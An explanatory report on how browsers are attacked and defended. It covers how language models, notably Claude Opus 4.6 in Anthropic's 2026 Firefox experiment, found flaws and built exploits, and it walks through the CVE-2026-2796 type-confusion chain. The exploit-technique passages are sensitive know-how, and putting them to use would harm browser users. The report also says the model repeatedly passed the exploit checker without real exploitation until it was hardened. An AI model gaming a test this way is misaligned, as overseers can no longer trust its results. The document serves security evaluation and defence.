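# AI exploit development and the threat from browser vulnerabilities

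## How a browser is attacked, and what stands in the way

A web browser downloads code from websites and runs it on the user's computer. The user usually doesn't know who wrote that code, and some of it comes from attackers. A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let an attacker break a security rule, such as the rule that one website may not read another's data. An exploit is a program or web page that uses one or more vulnerabilities to do something the attacker has no permission to do. Turning vulnerabilities into exploits takes skill, and language models can now do part of the work.

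The makers of Chrome and Firefox assume that their code contains flaws, and they rely on defence in depth, which layers protections so that breaking one does not compromise the whole system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an account by the browser's engineers, reports that a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox and that attackers generally have to chain several exploits together. Researchers who test language models have sometimes left out some of these layers. For example, a Firefox experiment in March 2026 ran without the process sandbox. Test results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were present.

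### The parts of a browser

Chrome and Firefox each run as a group of processes, which are running programs that the operating system gives separate memory and rights. The renderer process, which Firefox calls the content process, reads the web page, runs its scripts and works out what to display. It has few rights because it deals with hostile material. A trusted process, called the browser process in Chrome and the parent process in Firefox, looks after files, devices, saved passwords and the window around the page. According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, Firefox's parent process has the user's full rights and no sandbox, so only trusted code should ever run there. When a page needs something from the computer, the renderer has to send a request to the trusted process.

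An attacker therefore usually begins in the renderer and works outwards. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif's account of its own attack on Chrome in 2026, describes the possible routes. The attacker gets into the renderer through the JavaScript engine or the code that draws pages. From there, the attacker can move to the browser process, to the kernel (the core of the operating system), or to an intermediate process such as the GPU process, which handles graphics and has more rights than a renderer.

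### A memory flaw in the JavaScript engine

The attack starts when somebody opens a page that contains the attacker's JavaScript. Chrome runs JavaScript with an engine named V8. To make scripts run faster, V8's just-in-time (JIT) compilers translate heavily used parts into machine code while the page is running. The compilers leave out safety checks that their analysis shows to be unnecessary. If that analysis is wrong, the machine code can write to memory that it should never touch.

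The V8 developers illustrate this with a simplified, invented bug. A function goes through a list and replaces some of the numbers in it. Converting an item into a number can run a script supplied by the page, and here the script shortens the list while the function is still working on it. The function continues as if the list still had its old length, so its next write goes to memory that now belongs to something else.

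Such flaws are hard to eliminate. Rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language, whose compiler rules out stray writes, would prevent them in hand-written code, but V8's own compilers could still introduce them into the machine code they produce. Switching those compilers off would not be enough on its own either, since about half of the exploited V8 bugs were in other parts of the engine. Doing both would slow heavy computation by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more.

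According to the same developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process. Of those initial flaws, 60 per cent were in V8 and the rest were elsewhere in the renderer. These figures can only cover attacks that defenders noticed. The renderer contains a lot of old code. The bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2026 included a 15-year-old one in the handling of form captions and a 20-year-old one in XSLT, a language for transforming documents.

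An attacker who stops here can crash a tab. A test page that triggers the flaw is called a proof of concept. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that it shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity based on the symptoms of the crash, and generally does not build an exploit to find out whether one is possible. That is sensible for people whose job is to fix flaws, but it means that the number of high-severity bugs does not show how many an attacker could exploit.

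### Exploit primitives, and two older defences

Next, the attacker must turn an erratic stray write into a dependable exploit primitive. A primitive is a limited ability gained from a vulnerability, such as reading or writing chosen memory, that the attacker uses to build the exploit. In a JavaScript engine, the classic method is to find an object that records the start and length of a block of data, and to overwrite one of those values. When a script then appears to read its own data, it is reading memory the attacker has chosen.

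The attacker uses that power to try to make the processor run their own instructions, but must first get past two defences found in most modern software. Address randomisation places programs and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can write anywhere still does not know where to write. Attackers usually get around this with an information leak, a flaw that reveals an address or other contents of memory. Finding leaks adds to the work of building an exploit, and two of the five vulnerabilities in Calif's chain were there to leak information.

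The other defence is the rule that memory is never both writable and executable, so that an attacker cannot store instructions as data and then run them. Browsers have trouble following this rule because their JIT compilers write new machine code and then run it. Windows offers a strict version, Arbitrary Code Guard, which stops a process from creating or changing executable memory. Chromium's *Sandbox*, from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, lists it as a default only for renderers that do no JIT compilation. Attackers can also string together fragments of code already in memory, a technique called return-oriented programming, so the rule makes this stage harder but not impossible.

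### The V8 sandbox

Chrome has a further barrier at this point, the V8 sandbox, which confines memory corruption in the JavaScript engine, V8, to one region. V8 currently reserves one terabyte of addresses for this region and keeps its JavaScript objects there. Those objects hold distances from the start of the region, or entry numbers in a protected table outside it, instead of ordinary pointers, which could refer to any place in the process. An attacker who overwrites one of these values can still only reach another spot in the region or another legitimate entry in the table. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1 per cent or less.

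According to V8's current documentation, the V8 sandbox is designed on the assumption that an attacker can already change anything inside its memory region. The attacker is also assumed to be able to read memory outside the region, for example through side channels, which reveal data through measurable effects in the hardware. Only a write that corrupts memory outside the region counts as a breach. The sandbox is therefore meant to prevent an attacker from taking control of the renderer process, but not to keep the contents of that process secret.

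To get further, the attacker needs another vulnerability, a V8 sandbox bypass. When Google began paying outsiders for such bypasses, with Chrome 123, the developers described the sandbox as a sort of beta release with issues still to resolve. They were still hopeful, because nearly all the holes known by then were simple errors, such as a missing length check, which ordinary hardening can prevent. It cannot prevent the subtle errors in V8's compilers in the same way. Firefox uses a different engine, SpiderMonkey, so the V8 sandbox does not protect it.

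### Code execution in the renderer, and site isolation

An attacker who gets past the V8 sandbox has code execution, meaning they can run their own instructions on the target with the rights of the compromised process. Cheng and colleagues compare this to taking control of an entire tab. The attacker can then ignore every rule that the renderer's own code enforced and send forged messages to the browser process.

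Site isolation limits what an attacker can do after taking over a renderer process. Chrome on desktop computers reserves each renderer process for a single website, and the browser process blocks that renderer from getting other sites' data. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* assumes that the attacker can already run code in the renderer. The design aims to protect other sites' cookies, stored data and saved passwords, along with permissions the user has granted them, such as access to location. Firefox also loads each site in its own operating-system process, according to Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021).

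The attacker can still reach data belonging to the current site. That data is worth little if the page is on a domain the attacker owns, but it may be valuable if the attacker gets the page onto a site the victim uses. A "site" here is the registered domain name, regardless of subdomain, so a company's webmail and public forum can count as the same site, and an attack page on the forum could put the mail at risk. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* specifies that the browser process withholds cookies marked "httpOnly", which hides them from scripts, even from renderers of the site that set them.

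Isolation is also weaker on phones. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome for Android gives a dedicated process only to some sites, chiefly those that people log into, and only on devices with at least about 2 gigabytes of memory. Neither Android WebView, which other Android apps use to display web pages, nor Chrome for iOS has site isolation. A renderer exploit on such a device may expose several sites at once.

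### The process sandbox

The process sandbox surrounds the whole renderer, using operating-system restrictions to keep a compromised renderer process from reaching files and other programs. On Windows, Chrome combines four of these restrictions. The renderer has a security token with no privileges, which Windows checks whenever the renderer tries to open something. A "job object" stops it from starting other programs or using the clipboard. It runs on a separate, invisible desktop, so it cannot send messages to other programs' windows, and it runs at Windows's lowest integrity level. The Chromium project considers it nearly impossible to find anything that Windows would let such a process open. Exceptions include drives in the old FAT format, which have no access rules for Windows to apply.

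An attacker stuck here can spy on one site and act on it as the victim. They cannot read the victim's documents or install anything, and they lose access when the process ends.

An attacker who controls the renderer can try to get out of it through the messages it sends to the browser process. The browser process acts on the renderer's behalf, so it must check each request. It relies on its own record of which site the renderer is handling, regardless of what the renderer reports, and shuts down a renderer that reports the wrong site. An attacker can exploit mistakes in this checking code. Mozilla has published several from Firefox, which are now fixed. In one, a compromised content process could send a malformed number that the parent process treated as a reference to an object in memory. In another, messages sent with the right timing could make the parent process free memory that it was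 still using.

An attacker can also escape the process sandbox through a bug in the operating system, because Windows, macOS or Linux enforces the sandbox's rules. Sandboxed code on Windows can always call system services, and the Chromium project acknowledges that there is no practical way to prevent this. Chrome does block renderers from the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics, which is large and exposed.

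The two sandboxes have little in common besides the name. The difference matters most in tests that use a JavaScript shell, a program that runs a browser's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

| | V8 sandbox | Process sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the renderer process, around V8's objects | Around the entire renderer process |
| Enforced by | V8's own code | The operating system, with checks by the browser process |
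| Found in | Chrome and other software built on V8 | Chrome and Firefox |
| Gain from beating it | Code execution in the renderer | Code execution beyond the renderer |
| In a JavaScript shell | Present only if the testers built it in | Absent |

A full chain is a set of exploits that together lead from a web page to code execution outside the process sandbox. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rate code execution inside the sandbox as high severity, and also an escape that requires a compromised renderer. A chain that joins the two is rated critical, because the attacker can then read and change whatever the user can. Complete control of the machine may require another flaw in the operating system, unless the attacker escaped the sandbox through the kernel. Calif's work is a borderline case. It used three vulnerabilities against the renderer and two against the GPU process,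 and went no further. Chrome also restricts the GPU process on Windows, though less tightly than the renderer, so whether this is a full chain depends on whether that process counts as outside the sandbox.

### Zero-days, N-days and the patch gap

The danger from a vulnerability also depends on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so updating does not protect against it. An N-day is a vulnerability that the maker has fixed or someone has disclosed, but that remains on machines without the update. An attacker does not have to search for an N-day, because the fix points to the flaw.

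N-days are a particular problem for browsers with public source code, because developers add a fix to the public code before users receive it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in the public code and its arrival on users' machines. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) treats the gap as closed once Google ships the fix in a regular update, while *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security* (Rafa, 2026) counts until the fix reaches the user's machine. The longer measure is more realistic for users, because an update often doesn't take effect until someone restarts the browser. Ressler told Chrome's developers not to try disguising fixes, because attackers would work around it.

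Google has been shortening the gap for years. It was 35 days before 2020 and about 15 days in 2023. That year Google moved to weekly security updates, which it expected to shorten the gap by another three and a half days on average, 9to5Google reported. In September 2026 Chrome went from a major release every four weeks to one every two. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) justifies this change partly by the need to keep the gap small. Google is also trying out two security updates a week.

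### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without it, or how much less money, time or skill the attacker needs. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that already employs exploit writers may gain only speed from a model, while a criminal gang without such people might gain an ability it never had.

Three people at Calif, working part-time with help from several models, took three months to build their exploit chain, and the one who found the bugs had almost no background in browser research. Calif estimates that top offensive firms would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work. This suggests large uplift from the models, but the effect is hard to measure because the estimate compares different teams, relies on recollection for the teams without models, and was not checked by having the same three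 people attempt the job unaided.

Claims about uplift can also refer to three different quantities: skill at one stage, the ability to complete an attack, and the harm done. The first two can differ widely. In an invented example, an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting from a flaw to code execution in the renderer, and then a one in a hundred chance of escaping the process sandbox, so the whole attack succeeds one time in a thousand. A model that raises the first chance to nine in ten but doesn't change the second makes the attacker nine times as likely to succeed at the first stage, yet the whole attack still fails more than 99 times in a hundred. If an attacker using the same model has bought a reliable sandbox escape, the whole attack works nine times in ten.

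Harm also depends on how many people open the page, how many of them have updated their browsers, what the attacker takes, and how soon the browser's maker finds out. No test of exploit writing measures these factors. Calif reported its vulnerabilities to Google, received $117,000 in rewards, and harmed nobody. A cruder exploit that never leaves the renderer could do real damage if it ran on a site that many people use for email.

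## Before 2026: browser exploits as expert work

Judging how much a model helps attackers requires knowing what they could do before. There is little public evidence on this, because companies that build browser exploits for sale rarely publish how many people worked on one or for how long. Calif's estimate, one of the few available, is six months to a year of full-time work at a leading firm. Some individuals could also do the work alone. Manfred Paul won $100,000 at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest for breaking into Firefox and escaping its process sandbox.

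### What the work involved

Attackers who wanted control of a phone usually had to combine several kinds of expertise. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days attackers used in 2025, describes two exploit chains that began in Chrome. Each joined a vulnerability in the renderer with one in the software for the device's graphics chip and one in the kernel or a kernel driver. The graphics flaw in one chain was specific to Qualcomm chips and the flaw in the other to Arm's Mali chips, so neither chain would have worked on every phone. All the browser sandbox escapes that Google analysed that year depended on the particular operating system or hardware underneath the browser.

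Some attackers didn't need to escape the browser's process sandbox to get into victims' accounts. In November 2024, Google found a malicious script on the website of the Diplomatic Academy of Ukraine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the script used one flaw to run code and a second, in the cookie management of Safari's engine WebKit, to steal cookies that could give access to the victims' Microsoft accounts. The report mentions no sandbox escape.

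The work took skill but not always much originality. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) examined 58 zero-days for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, and found only two that stood out as new. The others resembled flaws and techniques researchers had already published. The next year's review, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), classed 17 of 41 zero-days as variants of flaws that were already public. WebKit's developers had fixed one of the 17 in 2013 and accidentally undone the fix in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022. Language models learn from published text, so they could plausibly help with work that relies so heavily on published techniques.

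### Prices and buyers

Brokers who buy and resell exploits publish some of their prices. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* lists a 2024 offer of $2 million to $3 million from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, for a "one-click" full chain against Chrome, which needs the victim only to open a link. The chain had to include code execution, a sandbox escape and a way to gain higher privileges on the device. 9to5Mac reported that Crowdfense offered up to $3.5 million for Safari exploits and $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits.

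Prices for browser exploits had risen substantially. In 2019 Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome on Windows was $1.5 million, according to Cyber Defense Magazine. An early list from Zerodium, a rival broker, put Chrome at $80,000 and Safari or Internet Explorer at no more than $50,000, as reported in Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. The lists don't all describe the same goods, so the exact rate of increase is unclear, but the rise is consistent with browsers having become harder to attack.

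Brokers' prices are also a poor guide to what an exploit costs to build. They are advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows how many exploits sold at those prices. The buyer is paying for secrecy as well as labour, because an exploit loses value once somebody else finds the same flaw, which Google reported was happening more often. Browser makers pay much less for flaws they intend to fix. Google raised its top reward for a single Chrome report to $250,000 in 2024. The $117,000 it paid Calif in 2026 was a small fraction of Crowdfense's offer, although Calif's chain did less than Crowdfense asked for.

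Attackers could also buy parts of a chain. In an announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense promised to price partial chains "proportionally". An attacker who could take over a renderer but not break out of it could therefore look for a sandbox escape to buy. But the supply was probably small, since Crowdfense's whole $30 million budget would have bought only 10 to 15 Chrome chains at its own prices, with nothing left for phones or messaging apps.

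The brokers claim that their customers are mostly government agencies and contractors. Many governments buy finished spyware from commercial surveillance vendors instead of handling exploits themselves. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) attributed over 60 per cent of that year's 37 browser and mobile zero-days to such vendors. Across all kinds of software, 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. A government with money therefore didn't need its own exploit writers, and an AI model that could write exploits would add little for it.

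Attackers often chose their victims individually. In December 2025 Apple fixed two WebKit zero-days that it thought attackers might have used against specific people, and TechTarget's *News brief* noted a possible link to commercial spyware. Owners of an expensive exploit have good reason to use it sparingly, because every use gives defenders a chance to discover it. Most web users were therefore unlikely to be attacked with one.

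Criminals used few browser zero-days. Charrier and colleagues linked nine of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to groups with a confirmed or likely financial motive, and the main cases they describe involved business software and a file-archive flaw. Some criminals did have full browser exploit chains before AI models could build them. In the clearest case, in 2024, RomCom, a Russian group that both steals money and spies, combined a Firefox flaw with a Windows flaw to escape the process sandbox and install malware. According to The Hacker News, a second group, probably also criminal, used the same two zero-days. It broke into a cryptocurrency news website and redirected visitors to a page that attacked them. This overlap suggests that the two groups had a common supplier, but doesn't prove it.

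### How many browser zero-days attackers used

Google counts the zero-days that it or others catch in real attacks. Its 2023 review lists 26 in browsers for 2021 and 15 for 2022. Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google* reports 17 for 2023 and 11 for 2024. Of the 11, seven were in Chrome, three in Safari and one in Firefox. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues say only that browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of 90 zero-days, or eight at most.

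| Year | Browser zero-days seen in attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26 | Google |
| 2022 | 15 | Google |
| 2023 | 17 | Cybersecurity Help |
| 2024 | 11 | Cybersecurity Help |
| 2025 | 8 or fewer | Calculated from Charrier and colleagues |

The rows come from reviews that drew on different records, so small changes between years mean little. For 2021, Google first counted 58 zero-days across all software, then 69 a year later, and 106 in its 2024 review with the security firm Mandiant. The fall in browser zero-days since 2021 is large enough to take seriously, but it has several possible causes.

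Better defences may help explain the lower browser count. Google credits measures such as the V8 sandbox with making exploits harder to write. Attackers also moved to other targets, particularly through zero-click exploits, which reach a phone through a message or call and don't need the victim to open anything. Charrier and colleagues believe that attackers also got better at hiding, and that this may have lowered the count.

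Nobody knows how many zero-days go unnoticed. Stone attributed most of the rise in the overall total from 2020 to 2021 to better detection and more disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had only just begun to note when attackers had used a flaw before it was fixed. Without those notes, the public would probably never have heard of at least 12 of the 58 zero-days in her review.

The browser figures also leave out parts of browser attacks. Of Chrome's 14 zero-days in 2021, ten gave code execution in the renderer and only two were sandbox escapes. Defenders sometimes caught only part of a chain, and some attackers may have escaped through the operating system. A Windows flaw used to escape from Firefox is counted as a Windows flaw. N-days generally aren't counted at all, even when they work just as well as zero-days. In December 2022 Google caught attackers using an already fixed Chrome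 flaw against Samsung's browser, whose users had no update to install because its latest version still ran on seven-month-old Chromium code.

Finally, the figures count flaws, so a zero-day used against one journalist counts the same as one used against thousands of people. They are most useful as a rough record of what defenders noticed. If models made exploits easier to develop, the count might rise, but it might also stay level if attackers relied on N-days or avoided detection.

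### What language models could do by the end of 2025

Models first became good at reproducing known flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The program runs with a "sanitizer", a set of added checks that stop it with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

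The first results were modest. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9 per cent of the tasks. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7 per cent with minimal reasoning and 22 per cent with extended reasoning. Long inputs were particularly difficult. About two thirds of the flaws had a known crashing input of more than 100 bytes, and the two models tested for the effect of input length solved only around a tenth of those.

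These scores soon became outdated. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2026 that by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had been "close to solving all tasks" in CyberGym. It gave no score with that remark and didn't say how many attempts the model had at each task, which can greatly affect the score. Models may also have seen some of these flaws in their training data. Wang and colleagues checked four earlier models for this and found no significant difference in performance between flaws published before and after the models' training data ended.

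Models could find some new flaws too. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects, which produced 56 crashes, and confirmed 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities from them. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an agent developed by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found an unknown memory flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. At the end of 2025, there were still no published examples of a model building a working browser exploit.

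People also find it far easier to reproduce a crash than to build an exploit. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Calif estimates that a Chrome exploit chain takes months, although that includes finding the flaws.

Part of the difference is that a CyberGym task ends when the program crashes, whereas an exploit writer has to keep the program running after the error. In one of the published examples, GPT-4.1 found a sample image among a project's files and altered it until the program read past the end of a block of memory. The sanitizer then stopped the program, which counted as success. An attacker would have gained an information leak at best, and would still have needed a way to write to memory. Some other flaws in CyberGym are "null pointer" errors, in which a program tries to use an address that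 refers to nothing and normally just crashes.

The agent also gets clear feedback, because it can submit an input, read the error report and try again. Exploit writers get much less, because a failed attempt often crashes the browser without revealing which part of the plan was wrong. They may spend days on an exploit primitive before learning that it cannot get past the next defence. The finished exploit must then work on the target's computer, where the layout of memory is unpredictable and no sanitizer reports what happened.

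CyberGym therefore measured an early part of an attacker's work. Wang and colleagues left exploitation for later research, which they thought would need finer-grained measures of success. Anthropic wanted a harder test with more complex flaws, like those in modern browsers, so it began by collecting old Firefox vulnerabilities.

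## March 2026: the Firefox experiment with the sandbox removed

Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, could reproduce a high percentage of old Firefox flaws. Because some of these might have been in its training data, Anthropic had the model search the current version of Firefox for unreported flaws, then asked it to write working exploits for the ones it found. Anthropic published both experiments on 6 March 2026. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, but about 350 attempts to exploit them produced only two exploits, which worked only in a test environment without Firefox's process sandbox.

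### The search for new flaws

Anthropic started with SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, because researchers can analyse it separately from the rest of the browser and because it runs code from the websites people visit. Within twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has released. This may let an attacker put harmful data in that memory. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, then reported it to Mozilla with a fix the model had written. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

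Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. The two-week search took place in January, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. The search covered nearly 6,000 files written in C++, a language that does not prevent memory errors, and led to 112 reports.

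Mozilla judged 22 of the 112 to be vulnerabilities. In its list of flaws fixed in Firefox 148, Mozilla (2026) rated 14 of the 22 high severity, seven moderate and one low. These ratings reflect crash symptoms rather than working exploits. The 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

The other 90 bugs were less serious. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that some were assertion failures, in which a program stops because one of its internal checks has failed. Developers usually find such errors by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. The model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzing had missed, even though Firefox is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. Mozilla concluded that other widely used software probably contains a large backlog of bugs that models can now find.

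Mozilla's engineers could trust the reports because each came with a short test that reproduced the problem. Many earlier AI-assisted reports to open-source projects had been false alarms, which wasted developers' time. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, said in the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026) that his team avoided this by running the crashing inputs on a separate copy of the program with a sanitizer, the same kind of added check that CyberGym uses. According to Carlini, Mozilla confirmed all of the resulting reports as real bugs. The method works best for memory errors, because many other security flaws never cause a crash.

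Nine of the 22 vulnerabilities were in the JavaScript engine. The others were in parts of Firefox that handle things like page structure, sound, video, images and stored data. Firefox 148 also fixed five flaws that Mozilla labelled as sandbox escapes, but two other researchers had reported those. None of the model's 22 findings has that label, so the model appears to have found many possible ways to compromise a content process but no way to escape the sandbox.

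Mozilla had to bring in several engineering teams to deal with the reports. Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that the company had treated them much like a security incident. Mozilla released Firefox 148 on 24 February, with fixes for all 22 vulnerabilities and most of the other bugs. Its own engineers then found dozens more vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

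### The exploit test

Anthropic tested the exploits in a JavaScript shell rather than in Firefox itself. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the shell in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* as resembling a content process without the process sandbox. They gave the model a virtual machine (a simulated computer), the vulnerabilities it had found and the inputs that triggered them. The model could write an exploit, run it, study the result and try again.

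An automatic checker then ran the finished exploit on a different system, in a newly downloaded copy of the shell. To pass, the exploit had to read a secret file and copy it to a specified place. Anthropic used a stripped-down shell that gave scripts no legitimate way to do either, so an exploit that passed had broken out of the engine's limits on JavaScript. In Firefox, the process sandbox is meant to block this kind of file access.

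Anthropic had to harden the checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without exploiting a vulnerability. Ben Asher and colleagues do not describe these tricks. Hypothetically, if a checker looked only for a copy of the secret in the right folder, a model could pass by copying the file with an ordinary system command. Running the exploit elsewhere, in a fresh shell, rules out that kind of shortcut. The hardening mattered because the test produced so few successes that one or two false ones would have changed the result. The researchers also analyzed one exploit in detail to confirm it was genuine.

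Ben Asher and colleagues made about 350 attempts and varied the hints so that the model looked at different pieces of code. Carlini said that in his own bug searches a model tends to do roughly the same thing each time it runs, so he names a different file in each run to add variety. The hints in the exploit test probably had a similar effect. They also gave the model some human help, although Ben Asher and colleagues describe it as minimal.

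Using the model cost about $4,000, or about $11 per attempt. Two attempts succeeded, so each exploit took an average of 175 attempts and about $2,000, not counting the researchers' time. The two exploits may have used the same vulnerability. Anthropic didn't say in its March accounts whether they did, but Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the flaws, and not reliably, when Anthropic later reran the test for a stronger model.

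The choice of a shell also meant that the model could not use the 13 vulnerabilities the search had found outside the JavaScript engine. That left at most nine of the 22, along with any lesser bugs in the engine that turned out to be exploitable.

Anthropic repeated the test with five other Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4.1 and 4.5), and none produced an exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.6 did better because it was more persistent and a stronger programmer, but they say the reason is unclear. Chance alone could explain any one model's failure, because a model with the same success rate as Opus 4.6 would fail in all of 350 attempts about one time in seven. All five are much less likely to have failed by chance, assuming each had a similar number of attempts.

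Carlini called Opus 4.6 the first model to show any "sign of life" at writing exploits, but he thought a human expert could do the job much better and much faster. The test did not include human experts, so this comparison is his judgement.

### How the model exploited CVE-2026-2796

Ben Asher and colleagues explain one of the exploits in detail. It used CVE-2026-2796, a flaw in the part of SpiderMonkey that runs WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a format that lets browsers run compiled code alongside JavaScript.

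WebAssembly code comes in units called modules. A module can use functions from JavaScript or from another module, but it must declare the types of the values it will exchange with them. A value might be a whole number or a reference to a JavaScript object, both of which are stored in memory as bits. If one side writes a number and the other reads it as a reference, the engine will treat that number as the address of an object.

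SpiderMonkey has two protections against such mistakes. When a module imports a function from another module, the engine rejects the function if the types the two modules declare for it don't match. JavaScript functions have no declared types, so the engine accepts them but converts every value that passes between them and the module.

CVE-2026-2796 let a function bypass both protections. In JavaScript, a programmer can wrap one function inside another that rearranges its inputs. To save time, SpiderMonkey removed one kind of wrapper and kept only the function inside. The engine had accepted the wrapper as a JavaScript function, so it had not compared any types. If the function inside came from another WebAssembly module, the engine should have compared types when it removed the wrapper, but the optimisation skipped that check.

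Usually this did no harm, because the engine still converted the values whenever the module called the function. But another way of calling the function bypassed the conversion. The first module's bits then went directly to the second module, which could misread them as a different type, an error known as type confusion.

The input that the model had found during the search passed the number 4 from one module to another, which treated it as the address of an object. The engine crashed when it tried to read memory at that address. An attacker who replaces the 4 with the address of a forged object can make the engine accept that object. Type confusion in the opposite direction turns a reference into a number, revealing the object's address and helping the attacker get past address randomisation.

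These were the model's first two exploit primitives, and both worked when it first tested them. Ben Asher and colleagues say that the crashing input already provided 95 per cent of what this step required. The model had found that input itself, but it was given the input at the start of the exploit test.

The next step was to read and write memory at any chosen address. The usual method is to change an object's record of where its data begins. In its notes, the model described this as circular because it believed that changing the record required the same ability to write memory that it was trying to gain. It solved the problem by using the same type confusion on a WebAssembly data structure. The engine finds each item in such a structure by adding a fixed offset to the structure's address, so the model could supply a false address to control which memory the engine read or changed. It then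 returned to the usual method, forged an object that could reach any memory in the process, and gained code execution in the shell.

Most of this followed a standard plan that the model had written down while studying a different flaw, a use-after-free, and kept to after moving to CVE-2026-2796. Stone had found that real attacks also relied on familiar techniques. The use of WebAssembly structures was less predictable and suggests that the model could adapt when the standard plan seemed blocked. Ben Asher and colleagues do not say whether anyone had published the idea before.

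They do not know why the model succeeded with CVE-2026-2796 and not with other flaws, but they think it may have been unusually easy to exploit. Many memory flaws give an attacker useful control only after the attacker has carefully prepared the heap, the area where a program stores data while it runs. With a use-after-free, for example, the attacker has to get the right data into the released memory before the program uses it again. CVE-2026-2796 needed no such elaborate preparation, because its type confusion led almost directly to exploit primitives. The model also did not have to combine several exploits to get past other defences.

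The flaw was also unlike most of the high-severity vulnerabilities found in the search. Mozilla's list describes nine of those 14 as use-after-frees. Opus 4.6's success with CVE-2026-2796 was therefore weak evidence that it could exploit a typical high-severity vulnerability in Firefox, even inside the shell.

### Anthropic's two conclusions

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much as creating an exploit. It argued that this gave defenders the advantage, since they can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

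The direction of the cost difference is plausible, but its size is hard to check because the announcement gives the price of the exploit test but not of the search. A full comparison would also have to include labour. Carlini said that a colleague had spent no more than a month, and probably a couple of weeks, setting up the search, and that most of the resulting software was reusable. Mozilla's engineers then had to sort and fix the bugs, work that attackers don't have to do.

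Comparing 22 vulnerabilities with two exploits also exaggerates the gap between the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them. The model could not have exploited most of the 22, because they were in code that the shell did not contain, and some of the rest may have been impossible to exploit. Even so, two successes in about 350 attempts is a very low rate for a test that included at least one flaw the model could exploit.

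Anthropic also concluded that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to last very long, given how fast its models were improving. Ben Asher and colleagues mention that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and in four months on CyberGym. Neither benchmark involves writing a browser exploit, so they are only indirect evidence. The failure of the five other models in the Firefox experiment is more relevant, but two successes by a single model cannot show how fast exploit writing was improving.

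Models also had more room to improve on CyberGym than Anthropic's remark about Opus 4.5 suggested. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent with one attempt at each task, so the remark may have referred to repeated attempts.

Ben Asher and colleagues warned that attackers working with models could write exploits faster than ever. They regarded their results as a minimum for what Opus 4.6 could do, and a skilled person could have corrected its mistakes or steered it towards the most promising flaws. But Anthropic did not test people working with the model or compare them with people working alone, so the experiment did not measure uplift.

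Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the subject. The announcement promoted Claude Code Security, the company's new product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla's confirmation makes the vulnerability findings more credible, but the exploit results rest on Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic urged developers to use the time they had to make their software more secure, and said it would consider further safeguards if future models became good at writing exploits. A month later, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done far better in a rerun of the same test.

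## What a test without the sandbox does and does not show

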